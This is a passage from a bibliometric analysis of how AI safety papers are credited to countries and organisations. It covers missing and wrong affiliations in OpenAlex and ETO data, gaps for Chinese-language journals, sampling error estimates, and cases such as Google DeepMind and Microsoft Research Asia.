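An organisation's total depends heavily on which papers are counted as its own. Google DeepMind has authors on 107 of the safety papers but led only 42 of them. The choice between whole and fractional counting has a similar effect on countries' totals.

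Another project has assigned countries to papers from the same conferences, but it did not separate out safety papers. In *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026) wanted to show how few papers come from poorer countries. They collected authors' affiliations from the conference websites and from OpenReview, which many conferences use for peer review, then mapped each affiliation to a country and each country to one of the World Bank's four income groups. Low-income countries accounted for the equivalent of 2.5 of the 5,286 papers at NeurIPS 2025.

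They divided each paper equally among its affiliations rather than its authors. If the four Americans in the earlier example all worked at the same university, the United States would get one third of the paper instead of four sixths. This rule shifts credit from a large team at one institution to a single co-author elsewhere.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues publish, for each conference and year, the number of papers they couldn't place, which is the most useful feature of their work for counting countries. They leave these papers out when they calculate shares, but a reader can use the numbers to work out how far the missing papers might change the result. The table shows this range for the upper-middle-income group, which includes China. The lowest share assumes that none of the unplaced papers belong to the group, and the highest assumes that all do.

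| Conference | Papers | Unplaced | Lowest share | Share of placed papers | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | 3,257 | 3.5% | 24.5% | 25.4% | 28.0% |
| ICLR 2026 | 5,352 | 12.4% | 26.9% | 30.7% | 39.3% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 5,286 | 19.7% | 23.6% | 29.4% | 43.3% |

The ICML figure is good enough for most purposes. The NeurIPS figure could be anywhere between a quarter and two fifths, although the extremes are unlikely because the unplaced papers probably come from several countries. Even a purpose-built collection can therefore have the same gaps as a general database if it relies on affiliations that someone else typed into a form.

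The gaps also vary from year to year, which would distort a chart of national shares over time. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues couldn't assign a country to almost 20% of NeurIPS papers in 2025, compared with less than 1% in 2019. For ICLR in 2017, they couldn't assign a country to any of the 198 papers.

These two projects could be combined, using the conference classification to identify the safety papers and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues' method to add the countries. For papers that the method can't place, someone could read the first page of the PDF. Checking all 2,328 papers this way would take only about 80 hours at two minutes each, and would produce a country table for AI safety at the main conferences with very few blanks.

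### How the selection changes the answer

A complete table for the three conferences would still miss a large part of the field. Only nine of the 2,328 papers are about AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Only five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the problem. Much of the work on these topics appears in preprints, reports and blog posts. American and British organisations seem to do most of it, so a conference count probably understates both countries' output.

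A narrow definition can also make a country appear weak in a subject. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* found little Chinese research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. As the report explains, this is partly because it counts only work on frontier models, while much interpretability research uses smaller ones. At the three conferences, interpretability is the largest safety topic, with 657 papers, or 28% of the total, so comparing the two results could make China seem to neglect the subject.

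Language models have made selecting papers much less work, but it still requires judgement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both, then scored some of the papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The first results were only 0.48 and 0.38, but they rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

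Deciding whether a paper is about AI safety should be easier than that, although there are many borderline cases. A paper on making chatbots more truthful might count as safety research or as ordinary engineering. The conference classification puts truthfulness in a separate category from safety, while Strauss and colleagues count work on reliability together with safety. If one country's researchers write more of these papers than another's, the decision to include or exclude them affects the ranking.

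Publishing the list of papers makes such choices much less of a problem. Concordia AI published its 2024 list, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released theirs, and the conference classification includes the model's reasons for each paper. Someone who disagrees can remove the doubtful papers and count again, which isn't possible with ETO's corpus.

### Reading a random sample

If the field is defined broadly, reading every paper is too much work, but a random sample can give nearly the same answer. A researcher can draw 1,000 papers at random from a list of AI safety research, open the PDFs, and record the country of every affiliation. The share of sampled papers with an American author is an estimate of the share in the whole list.

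The 95% margin of error is approximately 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of papers in the sample. If the true American share were 21%, as ETO estimates, a sample of 1,000 would have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.21 × 0.79/1,000), or 2.5 percentage points. About 95 out of 100 such samples would put the American share between 18.5% and 23.5%. The size of the full list hardly affects the margin, as long as the list is much larger than the sample.

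The margins for ETO's other leading countries are smaller in percentage points, but larger in relation to their shares:

| Country | Share in ETO's table | Margin with 1,000 papers | Margin with 4,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% | ±2.5 points | ±1.3 points |
| China | 12% | ±2.0 points | ±1.0 points |
| Germany | 5% | ±1.4 points | ±0.7 points |
| United Kingdom | 4% | ±1.2 points | ±0.6 points |

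A sample of 1,000 papers would be enough to test whether the United States is really ahead of China. If the true shares were 21% and 12%, the margin of error on the nine-point gap would be at most 3.5 points. The sample would also show whether missing affiliations have badly distorted ETO's figures. If 30% of the sampled papers had American authors, chance couldn't explain the difference from ETO's 21%.

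A separate collection couldn't settle the order of Germany and the United Kingdom, which are only about 0.2 points apart in ETO's table. Someone would have to read more than half of the 56,000 papers to be confident about such a small gap, so it would be more sensible to call the two countries level.

Reading 1,000 papers would take about 33 hours at two minutes each, or 67 hours if two people read every paper to catch each other's mistakes. That is much less work than building a complete collection, and the result would be far more convincing than another count from the same incomplete records. Software could do the first reading, as COMET has shown for arXiv, and people could check a few hundred of the results.

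The same sample can be used to measure a database's completeness for each country, which is the share of that country's papers that the database labels with that country. If 210 of the 1,000 papers have American authors and the database labels 168 of them as American, its completeness for the United States is 80%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If it labels 72 of 120 Chinese papers as Chinese, its completeness for China is 60%, with a margin of about 9 points. An analyst could use these rates to correct the database's totals, but only roughly. A total of 600 Chinese papers would become 1,000, with a range from about 870 to 1,170. The shares from the sample are more precise, so they should be the main result.

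Missing PDFs can cause more error than random sampling. If the readers can't open 5% of the papers, the true American share could be up to five points higher than the share they can confirm, which is twice the margin of error. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh failed to find the full text of only 19 of their 3,555 papers, or about 0.5%, but the problem would probably be worse in a sample with many papers from subscription journals. In that case the readers should look for an author's copy of each missing paper or write to its authors. They should not replace it with a paper that is easier to open, because such papers may come from different countries.

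The other main limit is the list from which the sample is drawn, because a paper missing from the list can't be sampled, however large the sample is. ETO could draw from its own corpus, but anyone else would need to combine OpenAlex, arXiv and the conference proceedings, remove the duplicates, and add what companies publish on their websites. Covering Chinese-language journals would require a separate list and readers who know Chinese.

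## Are the papers without a country spread evenly?

Papers without a country distort a ranking only when some countries lose a larger share of their papers than others. The most important factor is therefore how much countries differ in completeness, which is the share of a country's papers that the database labels with that country.

Studies of journals from China and Africa show that country labelling can be far worse for some groups of papers than for others. The evidence on AI papers is more limited and suggests a smaller difference. A difference of that size would shrink the American lead over China but not remove it.

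### How large the gap is

The OECD finds authors' institutions for only about 51% of AI publications in OpenAlex. It warns that this gap may make collaboration look rarer than it is, since a joint paper can look like one country's work if some of its affiliations are missing.

In OpenAlex as a whole, 56% of 187.6 million works from 2000 to 2023 had no country for any author, according to *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026), a study of how war has affected Russian and Ukrainian researchers.

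| Year | Works with no country |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 64% |
| 2010 | 60% |
| 2015 | 61% |
| 2019 | 53% |
| 2020 | 50% |
| 2021 | 42% |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2023 | 42% |

For 2019 to 2023, which is most of the period in ETO's AI safety table, the share is 45%. The changes from year to year also matter, because if a country's completeness had followed the average, its total in OpenAlex would have grown by more than a third between 2019 and 2022 even if its researchers had published no more than before.

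These percentages cover everything OpenAlex counts as a work, including many items that aren't research papers. The share with missing data can be very small in a well-documented part of the literature. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest*, took 2.06 million English-language biomedical papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of full texts, and looked up their authors in OpenAlex. The institution was missing for 2.8% of first authors and 3.9% of corresponding authors.

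*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) falls between these extremes. It tried to assign a country to each of 162.8 million affiliations in Microsoft Academic Graph, OpenAlex's predecessor. Identifiers gave a country for 67.5% of them, and the affiliation text gave one for about another 13%. Roughly 19% had no country, and that share was much larger for older papers.

Figures of 3% and 56% can therefore both be right for OpenAlex. Neither applies directly to AI safety, which has few biomedical papers and many preprints.

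It is also easy to underestimate the gap by checking only papers that already have a country label. Ding checked the works that OpenAlex labels as Russian or Ukrainian and found institutions missing for only about 5% of their author entries. But a work gets such a label only if at least one author has a country, so papers that lost every affiliation are excluded. Ding acknowledges that some researchers may be missed for this reason. Checking the papers labelled "China" would give a similarly reassuring but uninformative result. Measuring China's completeness requires a list of Chinese papers that doesn't depend on the database's labels.

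### The effect of publishers and journals

Missing affiliations can distort a comparison of countries because researchers in different countries publish in different places. This can happen even though most affiliations go missing for reasons unrelated to the author's country.

The clearest recent case is the loss of affiliations that Jahn documented in December 2025. In the September 2025 copy of OpenAlex, 95% of the articles from 2023 had an institution, but only 61% of those from 2025 did. In the next release, the figures were 84% and 54%. The share stayed stable for Wiley's journals, but for Elsevier's articles it fell from 94% (2023 articles in the September copy) to 6.3% (2025 articles in the next release).

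Suppose a database records a country for 6% of Elsevier's articles and 90% of other publishers' articles. Countries A and B each publish 1,000 papers, but A publishes 30% of its papers with Elsevier and B publishes 50%. The database would label 648 of A's papers and 480 of B's, so A would appear to produce more research.

OpenAlex seems to have since repaired much of this loss, judging by the German comparison, but a country table made from a winter 2025 copy of OpenAlex would still contain the error.

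Missing institutions are a longer-standing problem for journals outside the commercial indexes. In *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck (2024) studied articles published from 1996 to 2022 in journals based in Africa. OpenAlex had 1.06 million of these articles and linked 49% of them to an institution, while Scopus had 393,000 and linked 95%.

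The difference comes mainly from articles that aren't in Scopus. OpenAlex linked 82% of articles with a DOI to an institution when they were also in Scopus or Web of Science, but only 37% when they were in neither.

Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck also compared 60 randomly chosen records with the published articles. Of the 30 that were only in OpenAlex, 17 had no affiliation text and 23 had no institution. With only 30 records, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, but the result is in the same direction as in the full data. In the other 30, which the commercial indexes also had, the affiliation text was almost always complete, and only six records lacked an institution they should have had.

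These results cover articles in journals based in Africa, wherever the researchers are from, so they include a British team's article in a Nigerian journal but not a Kenyan team's article in an American one. Still, a country whose researchers rely on local journals will probably have more of its papers unlabeled than one whose researchers publish in the large international journals. The results also weaken one of the main arguments for OpenAlex, its wider coverage, because the extra papers are the least likely to have a country listed.

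Some researchers have found the gaps less troubling. *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (2026) left papers with no country out of its main analysis, but found that including them didn't meaningfully affect the results. Jahn cites earlier work, including *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (Alperin, Portenoy and colleagues, 2024), as evidence that OpenAlex used to have about as many country labels as the commercial databases.

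Both findings are compatible with the African results. Comparisons with commercial databases often focus on the papers that all the databases include, which are the best labelled. A broad conclusion about where American innovation gets its science can hold despite gaps that would change which of two countries ranks higher. Alperin and colleagues themselves asked for better affiliation data, particularly for countries and institutions that "have traditionally been less visible".

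### Chinese-language journals

A database may list a Chinese paper without its country, or it may not include the paper at all. Many papers written only in Chinese are missing entirely, so they don't appear even in a row for unknown countries.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, measured both losses in OpenAlex. They started with 1,987 Chinese-language journals published in mainland China, all from Peking University Library's guide to the country's core journals. OpenAlex had 734 of them, or 37%.

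For those 734, they compared OpenAlex with Wanfang Data, a Chinese commercial database. Wanfang had 6.45 million articles and OpenAlex 1.55 million, or 24% as many. Coverage was similar in industrial technology, the category that includes computing in China's library classification. OpenAlex had 34% of the journals in this category and 27% of the articles in the journals it covered.

Of the articles that OpenAlex had, 68% had a raw affiliation string and 44% had a linked institution. The share with a country is probably between the two, because OpenAlex can sometimes get a country from the address alone. Of all the articles in these 734 journals, including those missing from OpenAlex, only 16% had a raw affiliation string in OpenAlex and only 11% had a linked institution.

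Much of the problem comes from how Chinese journals register their articles. Only 27% of their articles in OpenAlex had a DOI. China's DOI agencies collect less information than Crossref and don't offer open bulk access to it. More than 94% of the articles were already in Microsoft Academic Graph, and OpenAlex has added few more since Microsoft closed it in 2021. Coverage was best for articles from 2000 to 2015, before most AI safety research appeared.

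Among articles in the Chinese journals, 32% had no affiliation text, while 24% had text but no linked institution. Among those in the African journals, the figures were 39% and 12%. Ding suggests that the main difficulty in OpenAlex is linking affiliations to institutions, since 89% of the institutions it lists have a country, but that doesn't fit these journals very well. Better matching software could help only with the articles that have text.

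Some of the errors favour China. In the largest group of articles that Zhang and colleagues matched between the two databases, OpenAlex had the right number of authors for only 15%. Many of these records came from the English version of CNKI, a Chinese journal platform, and most of those listed only the first author. If such a paper had a Chinese first author and an American coauthor, the United States would get no credit for it.

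ETO's tables also miss some Chinese-language papers, because ETO runs its AI classifier only on papers with an English title or abstract, and a paper must pass that classifier to count as AI safety research.

China has 5,057 fewer papers than the United States in ETO's table for 2019 to 2024, or about 840 fewer a year. Zhang and colleagues cite official figures of about 997,300 articles in Chinese-language natural science journals in 2023. If roughly one in 1,200 of those articles were an AI safety paper that ETO had missed, counting them would close the yearly gap.

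The real number may be much lower, because researchers in this field have strong reasons to publish in English and ETO already counts some of the Chinese-language papers through their English abstracts. But ETO's table uses a broad definition of AI safety, so one in 1,200 isn't absurd. Leaving these papers out is reasonable for a table of research that people outside China can easily find and read, but it makes the table a weak basis for claims about how much AI safety research China does.

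### Preprints and machine learning conferences

Records of preprints and conference papers, which make up most AI safety research, often have no affiliations. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) notes that arXiv's metadata includes neither affiliations nor countries. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that records in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of conference papers on language technology, give authors' names but not their affiliations or countries.

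The papers themselves usually list affiliations, but often without a country. In the ACL Anthology, only 38.5% of printed affiliations include one. For the rest, someone has to recognise the institution and look up where it is. This is easy for Stanford or Tsinghua, but harder for a new safety organisation that isn't in ROR. Such groups are probably more common in AI safety than in most fields, and many are American or British.

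Even with affiliations from the conference websites and OpenReview, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues couldn't place almost 20% of the papers at NeurIPS 2025.

None of this shows whether Chinese papers are more likely than American ones to have no country recorded. The closest evidence comes from Dunivin's *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of 157,446 papers whose authors used language models in their research. Dunivin took countries from OpenAlex and separately identified authors with Chinese names. The country of the first or last author was known for 42.6% of all papers, but for only 34.6% of those with a Chinese-named author.

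Dunivin then filled gaps using the authors' profiles, and the difference reversed. The country was known for 77.1% of all papers and 83.5% of those with a Chinese-named author. Filling gaps this way could therefore turn a database's bias against China into a bias in its favour.

These figures show that affiliations are lost unevenly in a literature close to AI safety, and roughly how unevenly. They don't directly measure how complete the data is for China, since many researchers with Chinese names work in the United States. If papers by researchers with Chinese names lose affiliations more often, both countries' totals will be too low.

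### How far the gaps could change the ranking

Suppose a field has 100 papers, each from one country, and a database lists the country for 50 of them. It labels 21 as American, 12 as Chinese and 17 as from elsewhere. The American share of all 100 papers is 21% if none of the unlabelled papers are American and 71% if all of them are. The Chinese share could likewise be anywhere from 12% to 62%. Narrowing either range requires an assumption about the unlabelled papers.

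If papers from every country are equally likely to be unlabelled, the best estimates are the shares among the labelled papers, which are 42% for the United States and 24% for China. But if 30 of the unlabelled papers were Chinese and the other 20 were American, China would be ahead, with 42 papers to the United States' 41.

Without assumptions about where the unlabelled papers come from, a country's lead is certain only when it is larger than the number of those papers. Here the lead is nine papers, and 50 are unlabelled. The AI Index figures for 2024 have the same weakness. The "unknown" category makes up 39.3% of AI publications, so the American share could be anywhere from 7.3% to 46.6%, and the Chinese share from 17.8% to 57.1%.

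These ranges include very unlikely cases, such as every unlabelled paper being American. Completeness gives a more useful test. The number of papers that a database labels with a country is the country's true number multiplied by its completeness, so the true number is the labelled number divided by completeness. Dividing the American figure by the Chinese one gives:

**true ratio = observed ratio × (Chinese completeness ÷ American completeness)**

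In the example, the observed ratio of American to Chinese papers is 21 to 12, or 1.75. The two countries are actually tied if the share of Chinese papers that the database labels is 12/21, or 57%, of the share of American papers it labels. For example, if it labels 70% of American papers and 40% of Chinese ones, the corrected figures are equal, because 21 ÷ 0.7 and 12 ÷ 0.4 are both 30. If it labels 70% of American papers but less than 40% of Chinese ones, China is ahead.

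| American completeness | Chinese completeness at which the lead vanishes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 51% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 50% | 29% |

The ratio in ETO's table is also about 1.75, so the same thresholds apply. Correcting for missing countries can also widen the American lead. If the database labels only 50% of American papers and 70% of Chinese ones, the true numbers are 42 and 17. This could happen if many American papers come from companies and small organisations that the software doesn't recognise.

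Germany's narrow lead over the United Kingdom is much easier to reverse. If ETO labels 80% of German papers with a country but less than about 76% of British ones, the United Kingdom is actually ahead.

Some differences within OpenAlex are large enough to remove the American lead. For the African journals, the rate for articles found only in OpenAlex was 45% of the rate for articles also in the commercial indexes, well below the 57% threshold. The difference seems smaller for AI papers. If Dunivin's original figures of 34.6% and 42.6% represented Chinese and American completeness, the true ratio would be about 1.4, and the United States would still lead.

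That calculation probably understates the difference, because the figure for all papers includes those with Chinese-named authors. If such authors were on 40% of the papers, the rate for the rest would be about 48%, and the true ratio would fall to about 1.3. The American lead would disappear only if they were on more than two thirds of the papers. Using the figures after Dunivin's repair would make the American lead slightly larger than it looks.

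As another rough test, suppose a database lists a country for 80% of American papers and 80% of the papers that Chinese researchers publish internationally, but for only 44% of those from Chinese-language journals. The American lead would disappear only if about 95% of the Chinese papers came from those journals. Missing country labels on papers already in the database are therefore unlikely to reverse the ranking by themselves.

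The result changes if papers missing from OpenAlex are also counted. OpenAlex had a linked institution for only 11% of all articles in the journals that Zhang and colleagues compared, and affiliation text for 16%. With either figure in place of 44%, the American lead would disappear if about half of China's AI safety papers were in such journals. For the natural sciences as a whole, the official figures that Zhang and colleagues cite imply a share of about 58%. Those figures are 997,300 articles in Chinese-language journals and 728,700 by Chinese researchers in journals of the Science Citation Index, part of Web of Science.

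The share is probably well below half in AI safety, partly because those figures leave out conference papers, which are very important in the field. ETO also has four sources besides OpenAlex, which should fill some of the gaps. Missing countries therefore seem fairly unlikely to overturn the American lead among papers visible in English. The claim that the United States produces more AI safety research in all languages is much less certain, because it depends on Chinese papers that these databases mostly lack.

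### Measuring completeness directly

A random sample like the one in the previous section would show whether the missing labels matter. In that example, completeness was 80% for the United States and 60% for China, a ratio of 0.75 for China relative to the United States, with a 95% range of about 0.64 to 0.88. If the observed ratio of American to Chinese papers were 1.75, the true ratio would be about 1.3, with a range of 1.1 to 1.5. Because that whole range is above 1, it would be enough to confirm that the United States leads among the papers on the list.

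Several projects have shown that software can extract most affiliations from the text of papers. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* used a language model to read the first 2,000 characters of each paper in the ACL Anthology and recovered affiliations for 73,501 of 74,029 papers (99.3%). It then looked up the institutions in ROR and found a country for 99.5% of the academic affiliations. That figure excludes companies, which matter more in AI safety than in many other fields.

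*AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of language datasets and their origins, applied fixed rules first and used a language model only for unclear cases. It identified the country of the institutions behind 98.2% of 13,462 datasets. In a check, 96.9% of the countries it assigned were correct, and it found 97.7% of the countries it should have found. It also got the main country right in all 100 records that people checked.

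Results are less complete when the papers are more varied. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* found a country for 92% of its papers, which came from arXiv and PubMed Central. It looked first for email addresses, whose domains often reveal a country, then searched the text above the abstract, and finally the rest of each paper. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) used OpenAlex's affiliations where they existed and had a language model read the first page of the other papers. People looked up the ones the model couldn't handle.

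Assigning even 92% of papers to a country would be a great improvement. Suppose a new count gave the United States 21% and China 12%, with 8% of papers unplaced. Even if every unplaced paper were Chinese, China would reach only 20%, and the United States would stay ahead.

The papers that exist only in Chinese need a separate search, because a sample from ETO's corpus or OpenAlex can't include papers missing from both. Someone would have to search a Chinese database for possible AI safety papers from 2019 to 2024, have readers of Chinese apply ETO's definition, and remove the papers that ETO already counts. Access is an obstacle, since Zhang and colleagues could study Wanfang's complete database only because one of them, Jianhua Liu, works there. If ETO's other figures are right, the search would have to find about 5,000 additional papers for China to match the United States.

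## How often is a paper given the wrong institution or country?

The database lists the wrong country for some papers. These errors are harder to notice than missing countries, because a table can have a row for papers with no country but not for papers with a wrong one. No test has measured the error rate for AI safety papers. Tests on other papers suggest that missing institutions are usually more common than wrong ones, and that many papers linked to the wrong institution are still assigned to the right country. Errors that do change the country matter most for multinational companies, small organisations, and countries with similar totals.

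### How software reads an affiliation

Matching software has to find an organisation's name in a longer line of text. OpenAIRE's *Affiliation matching* explains a fairly simple method from a European open database. The software splits the text at every comma and semicolon, then keeps only the pieces that contain useful keywords, such as "university" or "hospital", and the words near them. This cuts the average length from 90 characters to 35. The software then compares the remaining text with the names in ROR.

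OpenAlex wrongly linked University of Arizona researchers to a company called Optical Sciences. Their affiliation read "Optical Sciences, University of Arizona, Tucson, Arizona, USA", and the company has a ROR entry but the university's Optical Sciences Center does not. OpenAIRE's keywords would probably help in this case, because they give priority to the part of an affiliation that contains "University". They are less useful for companies and nonprofits, whose names often contain no such word.

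The results also depend on how strict the software is. If it accepts weak matches, it links more papers to institutions but makes more mistakes.

### What goes wrong

Sometimes the software finds neither an institution nor a country. In one OpenAlex record, a company's affiliation ends in "Jinan, China", but both are missing, so the author isn't counted for China. The address should have been enough to identify the country, since OpenAlex can take it directly from the text when no institution matches.

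If an organisation isn't in ROR, the software may also choose a similar name that is. OpenAlex found such errors when it checked organisations on government watch lists, which funders and universities use to screen researchers. It had linked a small American biotechnology firm to a Russian research institute with almost the same acronym, and Engineering-Physics, Inc. to Russia's Institute of Engineering Physics. Among about 2.5 million strings linked to 192 listed organisations, it found 6,191 wrong links, or about 0.25%. OpenAlex checked for only this kind of mistake, so the total error rate for these organisations is probably higher.

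Affiliation text can come from the wrong part of a paper. *OpenAlex: Features, Advantages and Limitations* (Borrego and Urbano, 2025) describes a record that combined the author's real affiliation with institutions from the funding section. The record also included organisations with no apparent connection to the paper, including a South Korean pharmaceutical company. Borrego and Urbano's own author profiles listed eight and eleven incorrect past institutions. Errors like these can spread, because OpenAlex sometimes fills in a missing affiliation from an author's recent publications.

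An affiliation can also be correct for the date of a reprint but wrong for the original research. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that helped start the current wave of AI research, came from the University of Toronto in 2012. A journal reprinted the paper in 2017, when one of its authors, Ilya Sutskever, was at OpenAI. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI*, found that OpenAlex credited the reprint to OpenAI and mixed up the authors, placing Sutskever at Google and Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI. This credited a Canadian result to the United States. Because the reprint had 18,199 citations, the error distorted a citation ranking much more than a count of papers.

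Authors sometimes indicate in the affiliation that it applied when they did the research. One affiliation in OpenAlex reads "Information Technology University during this research", which suggests that the author had moved by the time the paper appeared. OpenAlex links it to an institution, but the text includes no city or country. The name fits a university in Lahore, but it is also very similar to that of the IT University of Copenhagen. Only the paper or the author's other work could confirm which is right.

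Software can also confuse a company's branches. Cottier and colleagues found a well-known paper on image recognition, "Densely Connected Convolutional Networks", labelled "Meta (Israel)". The Meta author, Laurens van der Maaten, worked at Facebook AI Research and, as far as they knew, had no connection with the Israeli office. The label named the right company but credited the paper to Israel.

### What the tests found

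Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch checked papers that OpenAlex had linked to leading AI companies. For each company, they counted the papers whose raw affiliation strings contained none of the expected keywords, such as the company's name. The share of such papers averaged 9% across companies and was highest for Uber, at 22%.

The true error rate was probably much lower. Most of these papers had no affiliation text to search, and OpenAlex had the right company for all three of those that were checked. In other cases, the keywords missed a correct link. For example, OpenAlex correctly linked one affiliation string to IBM, but the string named IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center without mentioning IBM.

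They also found that OpenAlex had labelled almost all papers from SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, as the work of "Group Sense". About 98% of the papers with that label had some form of "SenseTime" in the raw string, so the researchers renamed the label. An error like this can remove a company from a ranking, but it has little effect on a country's total if both companies are in the same country.

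Missing links were a bigger problem. Searching the raw strings for "OpenAI" produced 236 papers, but OpenAlex had linked only 81 to the company. For DeepMind, the figures were 1,182 and 801. Even the text search missed the GPT-3 paper, because its record didn't mention OpenAI. Cottier and colleagues added 82 papers by hand, which raised OpenAI's total from 81 to 163.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAlex has changed how it identifies institutions. OpenAlex's *Institutions* explains that it previously relied on a model trained in April 2023, so organisations that joined ROR later depended on two backup steps. By January 2025, OpenAlex was also using "single search", a method that ROR (2025) developed with Crossref. In the second quarter of 2026, it restored 23.9 million affiliation strings missing from its lookup table, which returned institutions to about 20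 million works, according to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). OpenAlex introduced the new matcher in September.

That matcher identifies exactly the right institutions for 89% of strings. Strings in the other 11% can still be given the right country. For example, a string that names two French universities counts as a failure if the matcher finds only one of them, even though France is right.

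A test at École des Ponts, a French engineering school, shows how high the error rate can be for a single institution. In *OpenAlex: révolution ou défi pour la bibliométrie ?* (February 2024), Bordignon checked OpenAlex against the school's own list of 7,384 publications from 2018 to 2022. OpenAlex had 93% of them, but only 69% had a link to the school or one of its laboratories.

Bordignon then searched OpenAlex for the school's articles and got 4,494 results. About 24% didn't belong on the school's list. Most of these had a wrong affiliation, while others came from the school but weren't peer-reviewed journal articles. Borrego and Urbano therefore overstate slightly when they say that these documents belonged to other institutions.

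Many of the wrong links had simple causes. "Ponts" means "bridges" and "école" means "school", so OpenAlex had linked the school to addresses on streets called "rue du pont" and "Chemin des Ecoles", and in the town of Les Ponts-de-Cé. It had also confused two laboratories with the same acronym. Bordignon notes that Scopus and Web of Science avoid the address errors by splitting affiliations into parts and identifying the town. Such mistakes would badly distort a ranking of engineering schools but would hardly change France's total, because most of these addresses are probably French.

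Results were much better for Leiden University, whose name is more distinctive. In *Accuracy of affiliation information in open bibliographic data sources*, van Eck, van den Boomen and Visser compared OpenAlex with OpenAIRE using data from August 2024. They read 60 papers that OpenAlex had linked to the university, and all 60 links were right. They estimated that OpenAlex had missed about 12% of the university's papers. In most of the missed cases they examined, the affiliation text was absent.

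The sample was small, and the test included only papers that both databases held, but the error rates for Leiden and École des Ponts clearly differ by more than chance. An average error rate for all universities would be a poor estimate for either of them, and a worse one for an AI company.

Some users found serious errors after OpenAlex moved to a new system in November 2025. In *bad data quality for affiliations*, McCurley (2025) reports being listed at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, despite never having visited the country. In the same discussion, Simon van Bellen reports that OpenAlex had fully correct affiliations for 61% of author-article pairs from Érudit, a Canadian platform with about 350 journals. Another 13% had a mixture of right and wrong affiliations, and 26% had no correct affiliation.

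Van Bellen attributes this to OpenAlex looking for affiliations in footnotes on the first page, which doesn't suit Érudit's cover pages. The same software could therefore do well with one publisher and badly with another. A third user, Euan Adie, compared OpenAlex with several commercial databases before adopting it. He found that about 80% of articles in OpenAlex had correct affiliations and most of the rest had none, and that the commercial databases did about as well. Adie gives no sample size, but the pattern agrees with the Leiden result.

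### Laboratories with more than one possible country

Even perfect software can't settle every case, because people disagree about which country should get the credit. *The State of AI Safety in China* counts Microsoft Research Asia as a Chinese group, while ETO lists Microsoft as an American company. Microsoft Research Asia's *About us* page lists addresses in Beijing and Shanghai. Its papers are Chinese if credit goes to the country where the work was done, and American if it goes to the company's home country.

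The ByteDance safety team is the reverse case, since the company is Chinese but the researchers worked in the United States. One of the team's papers, on making language models forget specific information, appeared on the Center for AI Safety's list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023 and could reasonably be counted under either country.

| Laboratory | Where the researchers worked | Parent company's country |
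|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Research Asia | China | United States |
| ByteDance's safety team | United States | China |
| DeepMind's London office | United Kingdom | United States |

ROR has separate entries for some branches, which makes it possible to count by location. It lists *Google (United Kingdom)* in London, with Google (United States) as its parent, and it also has a British entry for Microsoft's Cambridge laboratory. But the software can choose the right branch only if the affiliation identifies it, as "Microsoft Research Asia, Beijing" does. "Microsoft" alone could mean any of the company's offices. ETO also combines different names for the same company before it assigns a country, so a London researcher who writes "Google UK" may count for the United States.

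Google DeepMind is harder to place. DeepMind's own entry in ROR and OpenAlex is British, which fits the original company. According to its 2024 accounts, DeepMind had no branches outside the United Kingdom, although it belongs to Google and earned £1.3 billion from research and development for other companies in the group. But DeepMind merged with Google Brain, an American laboratory, in 2023, and "Google DeepMind" now appears on papers by researchers in both countries, often without a city. Software that always chooses the British entry credits American work to Britain, while software that chooses Google's main entry credits British work to the United States.

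This could decide the order of Germany and the United Kingdom in ETO's table, where Germany is only 117 papers ahead. At the three main machine learning conferences, 107 safety papers have a Google DeepMind author. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because those 107 papers come from a different period and a narrower definition of safety, and some have other British authors. Still, one laboratory clearly publishes enough to close much of the gap.

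A table of where researchers work should use the laboratory's location, even if the owner is foreign, while a table of which countries' companies direct the research should use the parent company's home country. Mixing the two rules can count both Microsoft's researchers in Beijing and ByteDance's researchers in America for the United States.

### Nonprofits and independent researchers

Organisations without a ROR entry cause the most matching failures, according to OpenAlex. Small AI safety nonprofits are especially likely to lack an entry, because many are only a few years old. They also tend to have short names made of ordinary words, such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research. OpenAlex has found that such names make wrong matches more likely for companies and small institutes, and that there are few papers to train software to recognise how these organisations write their names.

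A nonprofit's paper can still be assigned the right country if it includes a printed address. Without one, the paper may have no country, or the software may link it to a similarly named institution abroad. A wrong match does more harm than a missing country because nobody has an obvious reason to check it.

An organisation without a ROR entry also has no category in ETO's data, because ETO takes the categories "company", "nonprofit", "education" and "government" from ROR. A nonprofit's papers can therefore count towards the right country but not towards that country's nonprofit total. As a result, ETO's data may understate nonprofits' importance to AI safety.

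Independent researchers have no organisation for the software to match. A paper by someone who writes "Independent researcher, London" can still count for the United Kingdom if the software recognises the city, but "Independent researcher" alone doesn't indicate a country. Papers written entirely by independent researchers are the most likely to be left out of country counts, because no coauthor's affiliation can supply the country.

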